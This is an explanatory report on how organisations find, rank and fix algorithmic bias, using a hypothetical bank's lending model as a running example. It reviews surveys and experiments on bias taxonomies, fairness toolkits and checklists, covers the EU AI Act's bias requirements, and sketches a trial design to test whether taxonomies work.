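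They first had GPT-4 propose stakeholders for each kind of system, with a handwritten list for loan applications in the prompt as an example. They kept four roles in each domain: the patient, marginalised patient groups, the developer and the healthcare institution for diagnosis, and the applicant, marginalised applicant groups, the developer and the company for hiring. ChatGPT then wrote short scenarios, each about a system with one of five biases: representation, measurement, algorithmic, evaluation or deployment bias. Readers chose up to two harms from a list.

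The answers went into a grid called an ethical matrix, with a row for each role and a column for each bias. Each cell shows the harms that at least half of the respondents chose, or the most popular ones if none reached half. The respondents were 251 students at two European universities, mostly in technical subjects and mostly aged 18 to 25. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, each student judged two scenarios. ChatGPT judged all the scenarios, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

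For patients, damage to health or well-being was the most common answer, or tied for most common, for every type of bias, ranging from 47% of respondents for deployment bias to 80% for algorithmic bias. For job applicants, the most common answer was usually a lost opportunity, which 58% chose for representation bias and 72% for evaluation bias. For marginalised groups, stereotyping was the main concern in diagnosis, reaching 79% for measurement bias, while in hiring many respondents thought the system would demean people.

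The harm seemed to depend more on what the system decides than on the type of bias. For each role in each domain, Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the choice of harms differed between the five biases. Only one of the eight tests found a clear difference, for marginalised patient groups (*p* = 0.001). Four others had *p*-values between 0.07 and 0.10, which the researchers treat as tentative. A larger study might find more differences, since each scenario had only about 16 responses.

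Next, the researchers looked for single pairs of bias and harm that respondents had chosen more often than expected. For patients, four of the 45 possible pairs passed the threshold, compared with about two that would pass by chance. In hiring, one of the strongest results linked representation bias to technology-facilitated violence against the system's developer (*p* = 0.004), but only 12% of respondents, about two people, had chosen that harm. The researchers acknowledge that some respondents ticked this harm for scenarios without any violence, and that the answers record perceptions and don't prove that a bias causes a harm.

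The bank could borrow the survey method but should not copy the percentages. For diagnosis, 42% of respondents thought that deployment bias would leave patients alienated, which error rates would not reveal. Loan applicants might likewise object that nobody could explain a refusal to them. The bank would need to survey real applicants instead of students and add a free-text answer for harms missing from the list.

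### Ranking what the review finds

Spotify's checklist has one row for each type of bias, where the team notes how the bias could affect the project's outcome, its priority, and possible solutions. This still left more candidate biases than a team could tackle at once, a problem that Springer and colleagues reported. To choose among them, a team had to weigh how harmful and widespread each bias was, along with business priorities. The researchers also warned that biases can compound one another, but they gave no formula.

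The problem still existed at the time of the 107 assessments. Teams told Ashar and colleagues that they lacked thresholds for deciding when to act on a measured difference. They also found it hard to put the work ahead of other commitments until the company made it an official priority. Among other things, they asked for a scorecard.

A simple scorecard for the bank might multiply two numbers:

score = severity × reach

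Severity runs from 1 (an annoyance) to 5 (a lasting loss). Reach depends on the share of the affected group that suffers the harm: 1 for under 1%, 2 for 1 to 5%, 3 for 5 to 20%, 4 for 20 to 50%, and 5 for more than half. Here are three invented findings:

| Finding | Severity | Reach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to business customers assume that the owner is a man | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Officers refuse more women than men whom the model recommends | 4 | 2 | 8 |
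| The model has no repayment records for refused applicants | 4 | Unknown | 4 to 20 |

This rule ranks an insulting letter above the refusal of a loan. Multiplying the scores assumes that severity 4 is exactly twice as bad as severity 2, and nothing justifies that. The bank could sort by severity first and use reach only to break ties. It could still correct the letters that afternoon, because easy repairs can be made out of order.

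The unknown reach is a bigger problem. If the reviewers enter 1 because they have no evidence of harm, the missing records fall to the bottom of the list, and the bank never collects the evidence. A range from 4 to 20 better reflects what they know. The reviewers can use the upper figure to decide what to investigate and wait for better evidence before they choose a remedy.

Measuring reach as a share of the group protects small minorities, whose problems would nearly always rank below those of larger groups if reviewers only counted people. It can also exaggerate a problem that affects three people in a group of five, so the record should give both the share and the number.

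The score also treats each finding as separate, although the last two in the table reinforce each other. Women whom officers refuse this year will have no repayment records when the bank retrains its model next year. That is a reason to address the officers' refusals early, but the formula doesn't include it.

Eticas grades each risk by the worst test result instead of the average. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published tests in which a language model disclosed personal data in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials, depending on how strongly the prompts encouraged it. An average of 45% would hide the fact that the model disclosed nothing under the mildest prompts and disclosed data in most trials under the strongest. At the bank, an average over all branches could hide one where officers refuse women far more often. But the worst of 20 small branches will look bad partly by chance,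 so the bank should check that branch again on new cases before it blames anyone.

Business priorities are best left out of the score. Springer and colleagues advise teams to present bias work as a way to improve quality or performance across markets, because product managers find that persuasive. But if expected profit affected the ranking, a bias against customers who bring in little money would rarely reach the top. The bank can record costs and benefits in a separate column, so readers can see how much they influenced the decision.

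### A completed entry

The entry below covers the finding about loan officers. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Personal loan model, one year after launch |
| Type | Deployment bias |
| How it could arise here | Officers can overrule the model without giving a reason, and nobody has compared their decisions by sex |
| Evidence | Officers refused 72 of the 1,800 men whom the model recommended (4%) and 108 of the 1,200 women (9%) |
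| Uncertainty | The gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 7. Women may have asked for different kinds of loan |
| Harm and group | Allocative: about 60 more refusals of women in a year than at the men's rate |
| Priority | Severity 4, reach 2 (60 of the 2,000 women who applied). High |
| Action | Officers write down a reason whenever they refuse a recommended applicant. A second officer decides a random sample of the same cases without seeing the applicant's name or sex |
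| Owner and deadline | Head of lending, three months |
| Test of success | A clearly smaller gap among applicants who want similar loans |
| Still unknown | Whether the refused women would have repaid |
| Next review | Six months after the change, then yearly, or sooner if the model or lending rules change |

At the men's refusal rate of 4%, officers would have refused 48 of the 1,200 women. They refused 108, which is 60 more. This difference is an estimate of unequal treatment only if the women's applications were otherwise similar to the men's. The second officer's decisions, made without seeing the applicant's sex, help to test this. If the gap disappears in those decisions, the applicant's sex probably influenced the first officers. If it remains, something else in the files explains at least part of it, and the bank should look at loan types or other clues to sex, such as career breaks.

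The test of success is deliberately modest because six months of data could show that the gap had shrunk, but not that it had gone. In that time the model might recommend 900 men and 600 women. Even if officers refused exactly 4% of each, the estimated gap would have a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Without this calculation, the team might promise a gap of under 1 point and be unable to tell whether it had kept the promise.

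### Getting the work done and repeating it

An action needs an owner with the authority to carry it out, which can be hard to arrange in large organisations. The teams Ashar and colleagues studied often depended on systems that belonged to other teams, and could not make those teams treat a bias as urgent. Some had inherited old systems that nobody fully understood. The bank would face the same difficulty if a fault lay in scores it bought from a credit agency. Its entry could name someone at the bank to raise the matter with the supplier, and state what the bank will do if the supplier refuses to help.

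The streaming company gave each product team a trained representative, who helped with the assessment and turned its findings into a plan of work. Ashar and colleagues credit the process with better data for tracking effects, additional safety mechanisms, and formal projects that improved recommendations and search. They did not compare these teams with teams that had no assessment. The process also relied on what staff could foresee, and the researchers leave it to future work to determine how to involve people who have experienced the harms.

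Springer and colleagues recommend starting with a minimal solution that a team can deliver quickly and then improve, but they add that it can easily become permanent. Setting a date for the next review gives some protection against this. For example, the bank's written reasons for refusals might be useful for six months, until officers settle on the same stock phrase and nobody questions it.

Some biases cannot appear before launch, so the repeated review should revisit the types the team set aside as well as those it acted on. For example, the bank had no decisions by officers to examine when the model was new. The bank should also repeat the review after it retrains the model, offers a new kind of loan, or receives several similar complaints. Keeping the same names and definitions each time lets the reviewers see whether a problem has shrunk or moved to another row.

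### What the rules ask a team to document

In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the bank's model would count as one.

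The obligation does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act and moved the starting date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. A system in service before its date can generally continue without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly, so a bank that plans to rebuild its model in 2028 should not count on the exemption.

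A team could satisfy Article 10 with a taxonomy of seven types, one of 23 or its own list, provided that it looks for the relevant biases and deals with them. Article 11 requires technical documentation that lets the authorities assess compliance, and smaller firms may use a simplified form. The bank's completed entry would be useful evidence but would not replace that documentation.

Because the bank would also use the model itself, Article 27 would require it to assess the effects on fundamental rights, including who is likely to be affected and how they could be harmed. The amended article lets the bank refer to its data protection impact assessment where the two assessments overlap.

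One part of the amended law that already applies concerns the data for such checks. To compare its treatment of ethnic groups, the bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which is among the "special categories" of personal data that EU law protects most strictly. Sex is not, so comparing women with men raises fewer difficulties. The new Article 4a allows organisations to process special categories when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among its conditions are these:

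- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Only authorised people have access, and no other party receives the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

These conditions protect applicants but make a review harder to repeat. If the bank corrects a bias against an ethnic group and deletes the data, it can't use the same records a year later to check whether the correction has lasted. It would have to keep summary figures, collect ethnicity data again and give a new justification for needing it. The ban on passing the data to others also makes it harder to bring in an outside auditor.

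A firm that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. No such standard on bias exists yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared.

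Two other documents deal with bias directly. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from two international standards bodies, describes sources of bias and ways to measure it across a system's life cycle, but sets no requirements. IEEE 7003-2024, from an international engineering association, is a standard for the process of dealing with algorithmic bias. A team that follows it keeps a "bias profile", a record of how the team has considered bias over the system's life, including who the stakeholders are and how well the data represent them. Neither document gives the bank the presumption of compliance that an EU harmonised standard would.

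### One entry, several frameworks

An organisation that answers to several authorities may have to report the same finding under different headings. Eticas tries to reduce that work with a crosswalk between its taxonomy and 18 outside frameworks. One of its entries, disparate impact on protected groups, covers systems that produce systematically different outcomes for such groups, typically worse ones. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match it to ten items in eight frameworks:

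| Framework | Matching item | Strength of match |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Article 10, on data | Close |
| EU AI Act | Article 5(1)(c), the ban on social scoring | Close |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | Control A.5.2, on impact assessment | Close |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Harmful bias | Close |
| NIST AI 600-1, on generative AI | Harmful bias and homogenisation | Outside item is broader |
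| MIT AI Risk Repository | Two discrimination subdomains | Close (both) |
| AIR 2024, drawn from laws and company policies | Discrimination and bias, protected groups | Close |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Output fairness | Close |
| W3C Data Privacy Vocabulary | Discrimination | Close |

IEEE 7003-2024 is missing because Eticas matches it only to the wider category of bias and fairness. None of the ten matches is exact because, as Eticas explains, a harm is a different kind of thing from an activity such as an impact assessment. The label "close" is also sometimes generous. The paper describes the ban on social scoring as narrower than the general duty in Article 10, yet gives both the same strength of match.

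The bank could attach the Eticas identifier to its finding about loan officers and retrieve the finding for each report. But the identifier describes the outcome, unequal treatment of women, and not its source. The bias comes from officers who overrule a model that may be sound, so evidence about their decisions would do little to show that the bank's data meet Article 10, which covers the data for training and testing a model. That evidence belongs more naturally with the Act's rules on human oversight. The bank's record therefore needs a label for the source as well as one for the harm.

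Eticas publishes this entry in full, along with the names and definitions of its more established risks, but keeps most of its test methods and severity thresholds private as part of its auditing business. Two auditors could therefore grade the same named risk differently, and a client comparing their reports would have to ask each auditor how large a gap between groups counts as severe.

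## Whether taxonomies help people find and fix bias

A bank's staff could complete every step of a bias review and not know whether the taxonomy helped, because they might have found the same problems without it. Three claims need evidence: that practitioners want taxonomies, that they can use them correctly, and that their systems become less biased as a result. Engineers may ask for a list of bias types and then misapply it, or apply it correctly at a bank where nobody has the authority to change the model.

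A limited search found no controlled test comparing people who work with a bias taxonomy to people who work without one, though it may have missed one. It returned more taxonomies, such as the survey by Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski. The evidence it found consists of interviews, surveys and experiments with related tools.

### What practitioners ask for

Two years before Richardson and Gilbert recommended taxonomies, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at 10 companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners, for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Many interviewees worried about blind spots, and their teams often learned of serious problems only from customer complaints or press reports. One interviewee said developers had a checklist for accuracy but nothing like it for fairness, and another wanted a short paper summarising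 research on fairness in language technology.

Of the survey respondents who were asked about tools for pooling knowledge of likely fairness problems between teams, 67% rated them very or extremely useful. This question is fairly close to asking about a taxonomy. But respondents also liked nearly all the other kinds of support, from designing test sets to estimating how much more data to collect, with figures mostly between 52% and 71%. They did not have to choose between these or give up time for them, so the survey shows that they wanted help but not which kind they needed most.

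Holstein and colleagues also caution that they may have reached unusually motivated people, because they sought out teams whose products had been in the news for bias. Even so, only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness at least "a lot" of priority, and 36% said their team gave it none.

One of the interviews was about a problem that a list of bias types could not have solved. Customers complained that an image-captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major stars from others. The developers had already diagnosed the fault, which a taxonomy would call "representation bias", and knew that they needed more pictures. However, nobody on the team knew what the missing celebrities looked like, so they couldn't check new images of, say, a Taiwanese star.

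People who train models may want software more than a document. Law, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases*, interviewed 11 of them at one technology company. Ten wanted a tool to detect biases automatically, and nine wanted it to also trace the causes in the training data. One said the difficulty lies in unknown biases, since known ones are easy to solve. Their interest in causes fits well with a taxonomy of sources, but they hoped a program would do the tracing.

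More recently, *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported on interviews about recommender systems with 11 practitioners at seven very large technology companies. The researchers held the interviews in 2022, before most companies had begun to build products on chatbots.

All 11 participants spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, which is at most four hours of a 40-hour week. A list of 43 bias types could take 14 hours to work through, which would use all of their fairness time for more than three weeks. Several participants also had trouble understanding their company's fairness specialists, a problem that a shared vocabulary should prevent. One had to ask what "inductive bias from recommender systems" meant.

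The quoted participants wanted guidelines as clear as those of the legal department, whose staff would tell them that they could not use a certain kind of data, and why. None asked for a taxonomy by name. A taxonomy can supply agreed terms, but it does not set rules for what a team may do. One participant did value published checklists, even those that did not quite fit the product, because they helped the participant think a decision through and feel more confident in it.

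### How well people use the tools they get

People's confidence is a poor guide to their understanding. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly a program suggests job vacancies to different groups. The 70 participants, half of them human resources workers and half job seekers, had no technical role. The researchers had created 10,000 artificial candidates and built in common biases by age, gender and language fluency, so they knew the right answers.

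Participants took a tutorial, answered questions about how the dashboard measures fairness, and then used it for about 17 minutes on average. They chose a characteristic, such as age, and named the group that fared worst. They set the importance of four fairness metrics and looked for other characteristics that might have contributed to the bias. Afterward, they answered the same questions again.

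Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. Yet the median score for understanding was only 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after. The gain was statistically significant but was less than half a point out of 12.5. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

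People could find the worst-off group without understanding the metrics because the dashboard shows which groups score badly. Participants' scores for understanding the metrics did not predict who would succeed. The only significant predictor the researchers report is time spent on the task, although successful participants were also somewhat younger. The researchers recommend several short sessions over one long one. But they did not assign participants to work for longer or shorter periods, so careful people may have both taken more time and succeeded more often.

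How well participants felt they understood the dashboard was only weakly correlated with their scores (0.26). It was more strongly correlated with how familiar they had already felt with fairness metrics (0.51). If a bank asks its staff whether they understood a bias report, their answers may therefore mostly reflect whether they have seen one before. Verheyden and colleagues suggest building short quiz questions into tools like the dashboard.

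The search for causes went less well. FairAware has a page that shows how characteristics such as gender and work experience are related, so that users can see what might be causing a bias. Only ten of the 70 participants used it for its intended task, and 16 named it as the least helpful part. Across the whole study, 22 participants reported feeling overwhelmed.

An earlier experiment tested whether the layout of a report affects which problems people pursue. For Law, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, 16 people who train models played a consultant auditing two companies' software for rating employees. They saw figures such as accuracy and false positive rates for combinations of ethnicity and gender. In both reports, software had flagged 12 figures as possible biases. One report listed only those 12, and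 participants had to click on a group to see its other figures. The other report showed everything and highlighted the 12. Each participant used both formats, in varying order, and marked the figures that deserved a closer look:

| Average per participant | List of flagged figures | All figures, flagged ones highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged figures chosen | 8.19 | 7.31 |
| Unflagged figures chosen | 0.56 | 2.25 |
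| Minutes taken | 6.58 | 7.73 |

Only the difference in unflagged figures was statistically significant. With the list, participants largely stopped looking beyond what the software had flagged, even though the researchers had reminded them that they could. The researchers had no set of correct answers, so they could not establish whether the extra figures participants chose in the fuller report revealed real problems.

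Both experiments tested dashboards, not taxonomies. A dashboard displays differences that a computer has already measured, while a taxonomy lists possible problems that the user must then investigate. The results still suggest two risks to test for in taxonomies. People may name a bias correctly without understanding it, and they may neglect whatever is not on the list.

There is little direct evidence on the use of taxonomies. The annotators of AI-generated code agreed closely with one another, but only after repeated practice with categories they had helped to define. The graduate students who tried to trace harms to their sources had no such practice, and many struggled.

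### Toolkits, checklists and the box-ticking problem

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) points out that participants in Richardson and colleagues' toolkit study did not apply a toolkit to a real machine learning task. The study is therefore weaker evidence about how toolkits are used than it may seem.

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, used a task closer to normal work. They gave 30 practitioners a dataset and asked them to explain how they would build a model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. Twenty already knew one of two popular toolkits. The other ten did the task without one, took a tutorial, and then planned a similar model with a toolkit available.

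Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not think about fairness on their own. Afterwards they discussed whether their model's output might be unfair, compared metrics and considered remedies. But six of the ten newcomers trusted the toolkits too much, as did four of the nine people with moderate experience and two of the 11 with the most. These users computed every available metric without asking which ones suited the case, or declared a model satisfactory when it reached a value they had picked more or less arbitrarily.

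The toolkits had no visible effect on whether people considered wider questions of harm, such as if the hospital should use a model for this purpose at all. The improvement among newcomers may not be due to the toolkits, because everyone did the two tasks in the same order and an interviewer asked probing questions throughout. One participant said the conversation had changed their view more than the software had.

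Some of the findings are relevant to anyone who writes a taxonomy. Several newcomers understood "bias" only in its statistical sense, such as the noise that a particular blood-pressure machine adds to its readings. Others had absorbed the popular advice to improve the data first and did not realize that a model's design can also create unfairness. A taxonomy with many entries on data and few on anything else could also leave readers thinking that unfairness comes only from data.

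For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Some feared that teams would complete a fairness checklist superficially and conclude that their product was fair. One recalled that people had treated security checklists this way, and their software had not been secure. Another warned that any checklist item about meeting a numerical target would be easy to game.

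Aviation has had worse experiences with checklists, whose misuse contributed to a series of airliner crashes in the 1980s. Pilots missed critical actions because they ran several items together or skipped ones that seemed redundant. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures.

### Co-design, workflow and filtering

One way to address these problems is to let the people who will use a document help write it. Madaio and colleagues began with 14 interviews, then took a draft checklist to two rounds of workshops. Participants attached notes to items they wanted to change and marked which items would be easy or hard to carry out. The researchers revised the checklist after each round. *Translation, Tracks and Data* (2019) describes an earlier checklist that Spotify developed in a similar way.

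The workshops affected the wording and order of the checklist. Items ask teams to "scrutinize" a plan or define their own fairness criteria, so teams need to discuss them to answer honestly. The items follow the stages of a project because participants wanted them to fit their existing way of working. For each stage, the researchers looked for "pause points", moments when a team would stop anyway. A bank might pause before it approves the purchase of new data and again before it launches a model.

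A formal process can also protect the people who raise concerns. Participants said that fairness work depended on a few committed individuals, who risked being seen as slowing everyone down. One described being an "annoying squeaky wheel". If the bank's procedure requires someone to ask about bias before launch, colleagues have less reason to blame the engineer who asks.

Participants expected to adapt any general checklist to their own product. Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied this adaptation in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, because resources written for every situation can be too general to use in any particular one. Taxonomies can also be too general. The bank could replace a textbook example about arrests with one about late payments, but whoever does this needs to know both lending and bias.

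Co-design has limits. Most participants thought it would be hard to consult the people a system affects, and several said their teams had no process for monitoring fairness after launch. The researchers kept both items in the checklist. If they had followed participants' sense of what was practical, they might have dropped two of the most important items. A checklist also doesn't change what a company rewards. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research that found gaps between how designers intend such tools to be used and how teams use them, partly because of organisational factors.

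Filtering is the usual response to overload, and people want it because a team can find more candidate biases than it can tackle, as happened at Spotify. Law and colleagues proposed from their interviews that tools could hide differences that are not statistically significant. In their later lab study, however, participants paid less attention to anything the software had not flagged. Filtering by significance is also risky for small groups, because small numbers make it harder for a difference to reach significance. One participant in the lab study marked a low accuracy figure that the software had not flagged, because the group had few examples in the training data and this was a reason to worry about the model.

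A team can filter a taxonomy more safely if it removes types of bias that cannot apply and keeps a visible list of what it removed. A bank that uses no images could set aside entries on cameras and lighting, but it should not set aside feedback loops just because it has no data on them yet.

None of this work shows that co-design or a better fit with workflow makes systems fairer. Madaio and colleagues planned to pilot their checklist with working teams, but their workshops measured practitioners' opinions of it, not its effect on products.

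### Whether the systems become less biased

The nearest evidence on finished systems comes from *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), a randomised trial with about 400 engineers. Most were taking a university course in machine learning, and 60 were freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability from details on a job application. The researchers then ran the programs on 20,000 people whose actual test scores they knew. They also varied the gender of otherwise identical applicants to see whether the predictions changed.

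The engineers worked under one of four conditions, chosen at random:

- training data with a realistic sampling problem, and no advice
- training data without the sampling problem
- the flawed data, with a short reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the flawed data, with the reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting for a skewed sample

Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of that benefit arose because engineers with good data worked harder and responded more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance (how much they scattered) rather than their bias.

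Giving engineers the paper on sampling had mixed results. Those who understood it reduced bias, but most engineers did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Understanding cannot be randomly assigned, so the engineers who understood the paper may have been better programmers to begin with. The published summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

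This trial did not test a taxonomy either. The paper resembles a single taxonomy entry that covers representation bias and a remedy for it. The engineers who received it did not have to work out which of several biases they were facing, so their task was easier than that of a taxonomy's users. Most of them still failed to apply the remedy. This suggests that anyone who lists methods in a taxonomy should check whether readers can use them, and that studies should test whether participants can apply the advice as well as ask whether they found it helpful.

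### A trial that would settle the question

A direct test would give three groups of reviewers the same systems and the same amount of time. The first group would receive a taxonomy with definitions, examples and tests. The second would receive a plain prompt, such as "List the ways in which this system could treat some people unfairly, and say how you would fix each one." The third would receive only an instruction to review each system before launch, with no guidance on bias. Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of reminding people about bias, and comparing the first and second would show what the taxonomy adds to that reminder.

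The researchers should assign reviewers at random, balance the groups for experience, and give each group equal time. Balayn reports in *Harmful Impacts of ML* that developers' concerns and practices follow no standard, so groups formed by chance alone could differ a good deal from the start. FairAware participants who spent longer did better, so without equal time a taxonomy might appear to work only because it takes a while to read.

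The researchers need to know the faults in the systems they give reviewers, so they could plant the biases themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a generator of artificial data with separate settings for different types of bias, which lets researchers add one type at a chosen strength or combine several. For a lending system, they might leave women out of the training sample, record late payments unevenly, and add simulated loan officers who overrule the model. Each system would come with a file on how its records were collected, because historical and measurement bias can produce identical data.

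One system should contain no planted bias, so that anything the reviewers report there is probably a false alarm. At least one planted bias should fall outside the taxonomy. If the taxonomy group missed it more often than the prompt group, the taxonomy would have narrowed their search, as the list of flagged figures did in the lab study. The researchers should also test the systems on a few people first and replace any bias that everyone or nobody finds.

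The graders who score the reports should not know which group wrote each one. Terms such as "aggregation bias" would reveal which reports came from the taxonomy group, so someone else should first rewrite the findings in ordinary language. The graders would then give credit for describing a fault correctly, whatever the reviewers called it.

The researchers would score each report on how many planted biases it identified, how many false alarms it raised, and how many of its remedies worked. To test the remedies, they could apply each one to the artificial system and run it again. Because they know the true outcome for every simulated person, they can measure whether a remedy has shrunk the gap between groups or only made the recorded figures look better.

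The invented results below show why a single score would not be enough. The systems contain eight planted biases in total, and the figures are averages per team.

| Group | Planted biases found | False alarms | Remedies that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Plain prompt | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| No guidance | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The taxonomy does much better on the first score, but its users have 15 findings to follow up, only six of them real. If a team has time for five and picks them at random, it will deal with two real biases on average. A team with the plain prompt has seven findings, four of them real, and would deal with almost three. In this example, the taxonomy helps people notice bias but does not help them remove it unless they have a good way to prioritize findings.

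**The number of teams.** For two groups of equal size, the number of teams each one needs is roughly:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, and *σ* is the standard deviation of scores among teams in the same group. The two numbers in brackets correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If *σ* is two biases, detecting a difference of one bias requires about 63 teams per group, or 189 in total. With two people to a team, that is 378 people, slightly fewer than Cowgill and colleagues recruited. Detecting a difference of two biases would take 16 teams per group, which is still far more people than the 16 in the lab study.

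Even a clear success in such a trial would show only what people can do with a few hours set aside and no product to ship. A large company that plans to introduce a taxonomy could learn more by randomly choosing which product teams get it this year and which get it next year. After a year, it would compare how much error rates differ between customer groups in the two sets of products.

An independent auditor would have to measure those rates the same way for every team. If the company relied on self-reports, teams with the taxonomy might report more bias only because they had looked harder, and the taxonomy would seem to have made their products worse.
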